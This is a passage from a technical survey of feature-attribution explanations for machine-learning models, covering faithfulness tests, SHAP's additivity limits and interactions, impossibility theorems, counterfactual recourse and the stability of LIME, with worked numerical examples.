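Shanklin and colleagues offer a general form for tests of a fixed model. A tester has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into a single number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

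where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the rule for assessing each comparison, and 𝒜 is the rule for combining the results. Larger values mean greater faithfulness, so tests on which low values are good change sign. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in this form and proved that each keeps its original ranking of explanations. Five of them are enough to show how the choices vary.

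| Test | Inputs to compare with the original | Assessment of each | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted change, sign reversed | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, reset to a baseline | Fall in score, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | Fall in score | One comparison only |
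| Area over the perturbation curve | The input with more and more of the top-ranked features replaced | Fall in score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The named features alone | Fall in score, sign reversed | One comparison only |

The table helps explain why two tests disagree. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve assess responses the same way, so any conflict between them comes from the choice of inputs. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation differ in all three columns. If every attribution were ten times too large, the explanation would score badly on infidelity, but its faithfulness correlation would not change, because correlation ignores scale.

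Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but this leaves several choices open, and each test reflects different choices. On this view, each test computes exactly the quantity it defines, so the tests measure different quantities rather than the same quantity with different errors.

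Their main argument is that a list of features can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone states what it claims. The explanation "feature 1" could mean that feature 1 is enough for the prediction, which is true of the either-or model, or that the prediction depends on feature 1, which is false. Once someone states the claim, the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness disappears. An attribution vector is at least as ambiguous, since a reader can take it as a prediction of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of a few important features.

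This argument is convincing. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the eight rewritten tests share one standard of accuracy, since all judge an explanation by the model's scores. That is weaker support, because their framework admits only tests of this kind. It excludes a different standard of accuracy, under which a faithful explanation must follow the steps of the model's internal computation.

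If they are right, practitioners should choose a test based on how they intend to use the explanation. A developer who suspects that a medical model relies on a hospital's code number wants to know whether the prediction would change without it, so comprehensiveness is the relevant test. A doctor who wants to know whether the listed symptoms would have been enough for the same diagnosis needs a sufficiency test. The intended use also helps determine which altered inputs are fair. Testing a claim about how the model treats real patients requires realistic inputs, while a claim about the function f can be tested on any input that f accepts. Shanklin and colleagues found that the intended use still left some choices open in their case study of credit-denial notices.

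### Faithfulness to what readers assume

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposes to complete it by looking at what people assume when they read an explanation.

Their case study was highlighting, in which a model marks the important words of a text. In some models, one component, the selector, chooses the words, and another, the predictor, receives only those words. Researchers considered these highlights faithful by design, because the predictor provably uses only the highlighted words. But the selector can make the decision itself and then choose words that lead the predictor to the same answer. In an invented example, the selector judges a film review to be negative because it mentions Iran, but highlights "disappointed". The selector could also encode its answer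 in the position of the highlights, marking the start of a text for one class and the end for another.

To see whether such a code was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict the decisions of three existing models from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On a two-class sentiment task, it was right 52% to 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carry some information about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not show that the predictor uses that information. There may be another explanation, such as important words tending to come earlier in some categories of news.

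Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that an explanation accurately describe the causes of the model's decision, and that the model also behave the way people assume when they see the explanation. People might take a highlight for a summary that the model made before deciding, or for evidence that it picked out afterwards, but the models with a selector don't guarantee that either interpretation is correct.

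Their alternative is to let the predictor decide from the full text, then select some words and check that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers can then safely treat the selected words as supporting evidence, and no accuracy is lost because the prediction still uses the whole text. In the either-or model, "feature 1" would pass the check. A reader would be right to take it as evidence for the output, but not as everything that mattered.

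Like Shanklin and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg judge an explanation against a claim, but they take the claim from what readers assume, not from what the intended use justifies. This is difficult when readers assume different things. For example, many respondents to the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues mistook a SHAP value for the prediction itself, and no attribution method could be faithful to both that reading and the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg also wrote their list of possible readings without surveying readers, and they concede that methods such as LIME and SHAP suggest no clear chain of causes for a reader to assume. For these methods, it seems better to state the intended claim first and then check whether readers understand it.

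Making explanations more convincing would not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg object to doing so on ethical grounds, because a convincing explanation of a wrong decision hides the mistake from the people who need to find it.

### Whether faithfulness is worth pursuing

Some researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the conflicting tests. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, judged some of the measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether developers should always aim for faithfulness. It studies graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its state using the states of its neighbours.

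They prove that an explanation can score well with one choice of perturbations and as badly as possible with another. In an experiment, they scored three networks' explanations on sufficiency, and the ranking changed with the choice of perturbations. The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof because the networks that swapped first and second place were only two or three points apart on a 100-point scale, while scores varied by up to nine points between training runs. Conflicting results don't make the goal unsound. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting results for the either-or model, but each result is correct for what the test measures.

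Some tests have defects that researchers can repair. Measures that delete the whole explanation at once, as comprehensiveness does, can't detect irrelevant features in it. In the either-or model, an explanation that names features 1 and 2 plus a hundred features the model ignores still gets a perfect score. Azzolin and colleagues found a similar weakness in a measure that deletes random parts of the explanation. Explanations that covered the top 30% of a graph's connections scored 18 points, while those that covered the top 90% scored 21. Their own version deletes a fixed number of connections, so padding an explanation makes the deletions less likely to hit the important ones. With this version, the shorter explanations scored 54 points and the longer ones 34.

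Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They call an explanation strictly faithful if every change to it affects the output and nothing outside it can. Many graph networks are injective, which roughly means they always distinguish different neighbourhoods. In such a network, everything close enough for its signals to reach a node has some influence on that node's prediction. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the entire neighbourhood or, if the network classifies whole graphs, the entire graph. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, so it is useless for finding out what that is.

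The proof does not cover networks that select part of a graph and then predict from that part alone. Azzolin and colleagues also note that developers can settle for shorter explanations that are faithful enough. But the problem probably extends beyond graphs, since almost every pixel slightly influences the output of a typical image network. Any explanation short enough to read must omit some of these influences, so a useful faithfulness claim needs to include a limit on how much the omitted features can change the prediction.

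## Additivity and the limits of a sum of contributions

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes a model that prices an apartment at €300,000, against an average prediction of €310,000. A nearby park contributes €30,000, the size of 50 square metres €10,000, the floor nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. The contributions add up to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction and the average. The sum property guarantees only this total, for the apartment as it is. It doesn't guarantee that allowing cats would raise the predicted price by €50,000, though an owner who sees the list might well conclude that. The new prediction would depend on the kind of model.

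### Models in which single changes add up

The owner's inference comes closest to working for an additive model, which is a constant plus one function per feature:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

The functions in an additive model can curve or jump, so linear models are only the simplest case. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that interventional SHAP recovers an additive model exactly. The SHAP value of feature i is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the population, even if the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP gives this result only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg also ran the standard SHAP software on an additive model of travel data, and its estimates lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

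A feature's SHAP value in an additive model therefore doesn't depend on the other features, and the difference between its values at two settings is the effect of switching between them. A single SHAP value is less informative because it is measured relative to the population. Suppose the pricing model is additive and half of all apartments ban cats. The −€50,000 is then measured from the midpoint between the predictions with and without a ban, so allowing cats would raise the predicted price by €100,000. If hardly any apartments ban cats, the rise is close to €50,000.

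A single SHAP value also doesn't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score, as the earlier case of a model with only income showed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2, the average score is 0, and the SHAP value is +2. Since x is above average and its SHAP value is positive, the person might try to raise x further. But the function peaks at x = 1, so any change lowers the score. The model has only one feature, so it is additive and the problem doesn't come from interactions.

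### A product of two features

Interactions between features add a different problem. Suppose f(x) = x₁·x₂, where the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 2. For the input (2, 0), the prediction is 0 and the baseline is 1.

If feature 1 comes first, the expected prediction rises from 1 to 2, because x₂ is still unknown and averages 1. Learning that x₂ = 0 then lowers it from 2 to 0. If feature 2 comes first, the expected prediction falls from 1 to 0, and learning x₁ then changes nothing. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives feature 1 a value of (1 + 0)/2 = +0.5 and feature 2 a value of (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5. Added to the starting value of 1, these give the correct prediction, 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

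Yet changing feature 1 alone has no effect, since 0·0 and 2·0 are both 0. Changing feature 2 alone raises the prediction by 4, which is also hard to guess from its contribution of −1.5.

| Input | Prediction | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 | Effect of switching feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +4 |
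| (2, 2) | 4 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −4 |

Moving from (2, 0) to (0, 0) lowers feature 1's SHAP value by 1 and raises feature 2's by 1. The user expected feature 2's SHAP value to stay the same, because feature 2 did not change. Feature 1's SHAP value of +0.5 at (2, 0) correctly reflects that 2 is the better value of feature 1 across the population, but this does not help someone whose x₂ is 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva found classifiers where features with no influence on a prediction get larger exact SHAP scores than the features with the most influence, according to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025).

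Kumar and colleagues use products to make a more general objection to additive summaries. If a model multiplies d independent features that each have a mean of zero, the expected prediction stays at zero until every feature is known, so the last feature added is credited with the whole prediction. Each feature is last in equally many orderings, so each receives f(x)/d, whatever its own value. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each receives 0.5. But lowering the first feature by 1 lowers the prediction by 0.1, while lowering the second by 1 lowers it by 10.

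Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are as uninformative about changes in a non-additive model as a deliberately crude rule is about changes in a linear one. The rule gives zero to the features that have no effect and divides the total equally among the rest. It satisfies Shapley's symmetry and dummy axioms but not his additivity axiom. Nobody would use it to find which changes matter most in a linear model. They also quote a game theory textbook that calls the additivity axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two", since adding two games often has no clear meaning.

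Another of their examples is a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People usually cite the temperature as the explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, and a baseline in which all three conditions are absent, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. These values rank the temperature first, but a reader can't tell from them that the beetle would lose its long wings without the temperature and keep them if only one mutation were missing.

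A defender of SHAP could reply that it was only meant to divide credit. Equal shares are reasonable for a product, because no factor has any effect without the others. Kumar and colleagues object to a different use of SHAP, which is to find out which changes would move the prediction. Developers looking for faults and applicants who want a different decision want to know this.

### A rising plot and a falling risk

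Practitioners often look at many SHAP values together in a dependence plot. Each dot represents one person, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using such a plot to examine a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, most others around that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and a 53-year-old has a value of zero. The doctor may conclude that the model would assign this patient a higher risk at 53.

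That would be correct for an additive model. But Günther and colleagues trained a model of 100 small decision trees on real heart disease data and found a patient for whom the opposite was true. Among this patient and the 50 most similar ones, the SHAP value of age rose with age. Yet when they varied only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

A small invented model shows how this can happen. Suppose a risk score depends on age, which is 43 or 53 with equal probability, and on whether exercise causes chest pain (angina), as it does in a quarter of patients. From 43 to 53, the score rises by 3 points for patients without angina and falls by 1 point for patients with it. When angina is unknown, the higher age raises the expected score by ¾·3 − ¼·1 = 2 points. When the patient is known to have angina, the higher age lowers the score by 1 point. The SHAP value of age averages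 these two changes, so for a patient with angina it is half a point higher at 53 than at 43.

In the dependence plot for age, the dots at 43 are at −1.25 and −0.25, and those at 53 are at 0.25 and 1.25. Every dot for the older patients is higher than every dot for the younger ones, yet the score of a patient with angina is 1 point lower at 53 than at 43. The score falls because the SHAP value of angina, which appears on another plot, falls by 1.5 points. In the trained model, the SHAP values of angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who had it, so other features must have affected them. Günther and colleagues suggest that age was one of these features, though the plot alone can't confirm it.

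### How far a model is from additive

Few trained models are exactly additive, but a doctor who cares about one patient needs the model to be nearly additive only for similar patients. Günther and colleagues proved that the dependence plots contain enough information to check this. In a region U of similar inputs, they measure how much the SHAP value Φⱼ of feature j varies among people with the same value of that feature. On a plot, this is the vertical scatter of the dots. If the average variance is at most ε for every feature,

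$$\mathbb{E}_{U}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\Phi_j(X) \mid X_j)\bigr] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d,$$

then some additive model g approximates f in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

The proof constructs g by replacing each SHAP value with its average among people with the same value of that feature. By the sum property, f equals the baseline plus the sum of the SHAP values, so the error of g is the sum of d deviations from these averages. Squaring this sum gives d² products of deviations, each at most ε on average.

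For the product x₁·x₂, the SHAP value of feature 1 is +0.5 or +1.5 when x₁ = 2, and −0.5 or −1.5 when x₁ = 0. The variance is 0.25 in both cases, and the same holds for feature 2, so the bound is 2²·0.25 = 1. The additive model predicts −1, 1, 1 and 3 where the product is 0, 0, 0 and 4. Each prediction is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. This equals the bound, so the bound can't be tightened in general.

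Because of the factor d², the bound allows a typical error of 0.13 in the prediction when there are 13 features and each plot has a typical scatter of 0.01. A tidy plot for age is not enough, because the effects of age may be spread thinly over all the other plots. The bound also applies only to an average over the region, so the error for a particular patient may exceed it.

Günther and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If an additive model is within ε of f at every input, including the unrealistic combinations of features that SHAP evaluates, then every SHAP value is within 2ε of the additive model's, and the variance is at most 4ε². So wide scatter on any plot is a reliable sign that no additive model is close to f everywhere.

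### What one set of attributions can't settle

An applicant or a doctor often gets the attributions for one input without a plot. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that these attributions can be useless for predicting how a model behaves on nearby inputs.

They treat the user's inference as a test between two hypotheses, for example that a somewhat higher income would raise the score and that it would not. The user sees the attributions and picks one. The test's sensitivity is the chance of a correct choice when the first hypothesis is true, and its specificity is the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores ½ on both, for a total of 1. The theorem has four conditions:

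- The method is complete, meaning that it has the sum property.
- The method is linear, which here means that in an additive model each feature's attribution comes only from that feature's own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that bend near the input and again further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The baseline doesn't come entirely from inputs close to the one being explained.

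Under these conditions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 for any test that uses the attributions, so the user can do no better than random guessing.

When income is the only feature, it gets the same attribution from a model whose score rises near x and from one whose score falls there, as long as the two models have the same prediction at x and the same average prediction. A user who sees this attribution and answers "rises" with probability p, and "falls" otherwise, is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. By linearity, the same argument applies to each feature in a model with several.

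The argument applies even to additive models, so removing interactions would not help. An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret than a positive one. If the score at a person's income equals the average, income gets zero even if the curve is steep there. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a clinical-trial analysis that misread Shapley values near zero in this way.

The theorem applies to SHAP and to Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one. It limits what users can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is too broad because SHAP is both complete and linear.

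The theorem is also a worst-case result. A user who knows that a bank's score never falls as income rises can rule out the second model without the attribution. The theorem can't show how often attributions fail on ordinary trained models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on eight datasets and found that attribution methods could do little better than guessing on these too. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The paper defines an informative explanation as one that reduces the complexity of the set of models that a user must still consider possible. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees without further assumptions.

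Some inferences remain possible. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's difference from its mean gives the weight, which predicts the effect of any change in that feature. Derivatives correctly describe the effects of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. A loan applicant could learn the effect of another $5,000 of income from one extra prediction. This is much better evidence than an attribution. However, testing many combinations of changes takes many more predictions, and applicants usually have no access to the model.

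### Reporting the interactions separately

One way to handle interactions is to give each its own number. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the values behind SHAP split any model into separate effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 0), feature 1 has an effect of +1, feature 2 an effect of −1, and the pair an effect of −1. Adding these to the baseline of 1 gives the model's output, 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

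An ordinary SHAP value consists of the feature's own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d} f_{1 \dots d}$$

Feature 1 gets 1 − ½ = +0.5, as before. The formula also shows that a feature can take part in several interactions and still have a SHAP value of zero if its shares of them cancel out.

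Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values report the effects of all groups of up to n features. Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap also do this, in somewhat different ways. With the interventional version of SHAP, all three give the same exact answer if the model has no interactions among more than n features. If it has larger interactions, each method has to divide their effects among the smaller groups, just as ordinary Shapley values divide interactions among single features.

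The owner of the input (2, 0) can tell from the extra numbers that feature 1 doesn't act alone, but those numbers describe only one input. To see that switching feature 1 has no effect, the owner also needs the values at (0, 0), where feature 1's own effect is 2 lower and the pair's is 2 higher. Plots of the effects would show this, and a heat map works well for a pair.

Interactions among many features are hard to interpret and to estimate. A model with 10 features has 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their estimates on checkerboard functions, whose only effect is an interaction among a chosen number of features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it would have taken an impractical number of samples, and small samples produced false effects for smaller groups. A random forest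 they trained to predict income relied on very high-order interactions, so a list of pairwise interactions would omit much of what that model does.

### Comparing a model with an additive one

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) propose a simpler check, which is to train an additive model on the same data as the black box. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it falls well short, the black box probably depends on interactions that SHAP values don't show. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if the class is free of interactions. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, because Enouen and Liu treat SHAP values as functions over all inputs, and a user with the whole curve can see where it bends.

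They tried this on three datasets. For the bird photographs, the additive model added up evidence from single patches, and the version with interactions used three-by-three blocks of patches.

| Task | Black box | Additive model | Additive model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Main tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
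| Bird species, 200 classes (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family, 37 classes (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

The additive model was inadequate each time. In the bike data, hour and type of day obviously interact, since the busy hours on working days differ from those at weekends. In the tree data, the information in altitude and soil type partly overlaps, because some soils occur only at high or low altitudes.

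An additive model's accuracy doesn't prove whether SHAP misleads. If the model is inaccurate, a better design or training procedure might improve it, especially for images, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge. An accurate additive model doesn't show that SHAP is safe either, because the black box may still have strong interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar known cases, tended to be less accurate than additive models but had very strong interactions. An additive model would pass the accuracy test against such a classifier, even though the classifier's SHAP values would mix many interactions together. A safer test is to train the additive model to reproduce the black box's predictions, which Enouen and Liu mention as an alternative.

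Another problem arises when features are correlated. Enouen and Liu prove that some additive models then still have interactions in the sense relevant to conditional SHAP, the method they use. Suppose a model uses only feature 1, and feature 2 is always an exact copy of it. An additive model reproduces the predictions perfectly, but conditional SHAP gives each feature half the credit, even though changing feature 2 alone would not change the prediction.

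On the bike and tree data, the additive models with a few interactions did slightly better than the black boxes. Enouen and Liu conclude that in such cases a practitioner should use the readable model instead of explaining the black box. For bird classification, the additive model was 18 percentage points less accurate than the network at naming the species, even with interactions among neighbouring patches. Anyone who needs the network's accuracy therefore has to use it, even though its SHAP values probably leave out much of how it works.

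## Stability across similar cases, repeated runs and different methods

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (approve) for every applicant who earns more than $50,000 and 0 (reject) for everyone else. Half the population earns more than $50,000, so the baseline is 0.5. Since income is the only feature, the sum property fixes its SHAP value at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for an applicant who earns $49,000 and at 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for one who earns $51,000. These applicants have almost the same income but get opposite explanations, both of which are correct. The model is additive, so interactions between features don't cause the difference.

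Many practitioners expect similar people to get similar explanations, repeated runs of a method to give the same explanation, and different methods to agree about the same prediction. People call all three "stability", but these expectations fail for different reasons, and in some cases the failure is not an error.

### Similar people

A common way to measure stability across similar inputs comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For an input x₀, they search the neighbourhood for the input whose explanation differs most, relative to its distance from x₀:

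$$L(x_0) = \max_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_0)\|}{\|x - x_0\|}$$

An explanation is locally stable if L is small, though how small it needs to be depends on the application. In the bank's model, the SHAP values at 49 and 51 differ by 1 over a distance of 2, which gives a ratio of 0.5. At 49.9 and 50.1 the ratio is 5, and it grows without limit as the two points approach the threshold from either side.

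Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but that their explanations of a small neural network varied a lot between neighbouring inputs. They also found two photographs of a dog that look almost identical. An image network labelled them "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their saliency maps were very different. This seems worse than the bank's case, because the prediction hardly changed. But a saliency map shows derivatives, and a function's slope can change sharply while its value stays nearly the same, so both maps may be accurate.

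SHAP values can't be stable where the model's prediction jumps. Günther and colleagues (2026) point out that if the SHAP value of each feature j changes by at most εⱼ within a region, the sum property limits the change in the prediction to ε₁ + … + ε_d.

Other methods can be stable across similar cases, but they describe how the model behaves around an input rather than its decision at that input. C-LIME, for example, adds normally distributed noise to the input and fits a linear model to the results. With a standard deviation of 5, it gives income a slope of about 0.078 at both 49 and 51. This slope correctly suggests that a higher income tends to help around 50, but it doesn't show that one of the two applicants already has the loan. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that explanations from C-LIME and SmoothGrad, which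 averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, always change gradually as the input changes, although the guarantee is weaker for steep models and small amounts of noise.

Plain gradients are even more stable in this example because they are zero at both 49 and 51, but a reader could conclude from the zeros that income doesn't matter. A high stability score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good.

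Much of the instability comes from the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that explanations tend to be more stable when the model is smooth. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, add that users and models may differ in which cases they treat as similar. A loan officer may see no difference between incomes of 49 and 51, but it is the only difference that affects the decision of this bank's model.

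Whether an explanation should show such jumps depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including artefacts, while someone who wants to learn about the underlying phenomenon needs to see the features that the model uses consistently. The bank's developers are debugging, so a jump from −0.5 to +0.5 could alert them to a hard threshold they didn't intend.

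### The applicant who saves $10,000

Counterfactual explanations raise the same problem in a more practical form. The loan applicant who needs to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000 will be two years older, at 34, by the time she has saved the money, and she may also earn more. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions she may make. Here x₀ is her current data, x_C is the counterfactual, and the bank approves anyone with a score f(x) of at least t.

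- **Monotonicity.** A balance above $14,000 is also enough. Formally, f(x_C + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ stands for one extra unit of feature j.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** Small changes in her other features don't matter. Formally, there is a box around x_C in which every input scores at least t.
- **Stability around the input.** The same change would work for similar applicants. Formally, there is a box around x₀ in which every x has f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀).

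Any of these can fail while the counterfactual remains correct. Suppose the bank's model requires $14,000 from applicants under 33 and $20,000 from everyone else. The explanation is true when she receives it, and monotonicity holds because having more money never leads to a rejection. But when she returns at 34 with $14,000, the bank rejects her again. Monotonicity fails in an example from Günther and colleagues, which uses a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The counterfactual recommends longer working hours, but working even longer would lead to another rejection.

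### Useful advice sometimes has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can guarantee, for every model, that its advice is always useful and never very different for similar people.

Recourse means changes that a person can make to get a better decision. Fokkema and colleagues assume that a person can move at most a distance δ from x, and call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards some reachable input y that brings enough improvement:

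$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0$$

This requirement is lenient. Any direction that works is acceptable, the length of the vector doesn't matter, and the attribution can be anything if no reachable input is good enough. Robustness means that φ is continuous, so a tiny change in the input never causes an abrupt change in the explanation. Apart from trivial cases, the theorem covers any measure of improvement that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For each such measure, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

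The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose people want to raise their score by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Anyone with x above 0.75 has to move right, because moving left can't gain enough. Anyone below −0.75 has to move left, and people in between can go either way. The attribution must therefore be negative on the far left and positive on the far right. If it is continuous, it has to pass through zero somewhere between, where it gives no direction to a person who could have improved their score. SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is continuous but gives no direction at x = 0.

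Counterfactuals can give similar people opposite advice that is valid for both. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the nearest counterfactual for each person is straight outwards from the centre. Two people very close together on opposite sides of the centre are therefore told to move in opposite directions, and both would be accepted if they moved far enough to leave the circle.

Some models don't have this problem. Fokkema and colleagues also proved that nearest counterfactuals change gradually if the model is continuous and the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The bank's rule is discontinuous, but its nearest counterfactuals also change gradually. An applicant who earns 49 needs about 1 more, and this amount shrinks smoothly to zero as income approaches 50. The advice is therefore stable, even though the SHAP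 values for the same model jump.

But few models are this simple. The conflict arises whenever some people must move in one direction, others must move in the opposite direction, and those between them can move in either. Fokkema and colleagues expect this in most models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks. They argue that recourse should come first, which seems right, since consistent advice doesn't help people if it doesn't work for them. They also suggest showing several possible directions. In the x² example, people in the middle would see both directions, so their list would share one with the lists of people on either side.

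### What one explanation rules out

The loan applicant can't tell from the counterfactual whether her assumptions hold. In their 2025 paper on informative explanations, Günther and colleagues ask more generally what a single explanation reveals about a model. They assume the user knows that the model belongs to some class 𝓕, such as all decision trees, and has seen the prediction f(x₀). The models in 𝓕 that give this prediction form the set 𝓕_predict. Those that also give the same explanation form the smaller set 𝓕_explain.

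Ruling out a few models isn't enough. An explanation is informative only if 𝓕_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than 𝓕_predict. For a set of functions 𝓖, this is

$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

where the xᵢ are n random inputs and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. It measures how well the best function in the set can match random labels. If the functions left over after the explanation can match them just as well as before, the model could still behave in practically any way that was possible before.

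| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slopes that change gradually |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited steepness |

The proof for gradients takes the function in 𝓕_predict that best matches the random labels and changes it in a tiny region around x₀ to give it the required gradient there. If the region is small enough, it contains none of the n random inputs, so the function matches the labels as well as before. SHAP values depend on a much larger part of the input space, but a similar argument works for deep trees because they are flexible enough, and even for additive models whose component functions are deep trees.

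A guarantee of local stability blocks this trick. For gradients, it means that those at any two inputs within a distance r of x₀ differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. The function then cannot bend sharply right next to x₀, so its gradient there limits how it can behave at surrounding inputs. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative about differentiable functions with limited slopes when they have this guarantee, but not without it. Their 2026 paper extends the result to SHAP values with small enough tolerances εⱼ and to counterfactuals that are stable in either of the senses above, though monotonicity alone is not enough.

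At the income-only bank, an applicant who earns 40 gets a SHAP value of −0.5, which doesn't rule out approval at an income of 41. Suppose the bank also guarantees that, for all incomes from 35 to 45, the SHAP value stays within 0.1 of its value at 40. By the sum property, the prediction then stays within 0.1 of 0, so the applicant knows that earning 5 more would not be enough. The applicant could conclude this from the guarantee and the rejection alone, without knowing that the SHAP value was −0.5.

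These results depend on what the user knows about the model. Someone who knows that the bank uses a shallow decision tree does learn something from SHAP values. The definition is also lenient, since any reduction in complexity counts, and a guarantee might cover a region too small to be useful. The guarantee has to come from someone with access to the model, because one explanation doesn't reveal what the explanations of neighbouring inputs look like.

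### Running the same method again

When a method gives two different explanations for the same person and the same model, the difference must come from the method. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls LIME stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations. LIME often fails this test because it draws new random perturbations each time. *S-LIME* (2021) gives an example using one case from a breast cancer dataset and a model of 500 decision trees, in which even the top three features changed order between runs. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME.

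Users can make a result reproducible by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. This is useful for record-keeping, but it only repeats one arbitrary draw. Using more perturbations does reduce the error, although it is hard to know in advance how many are enough.

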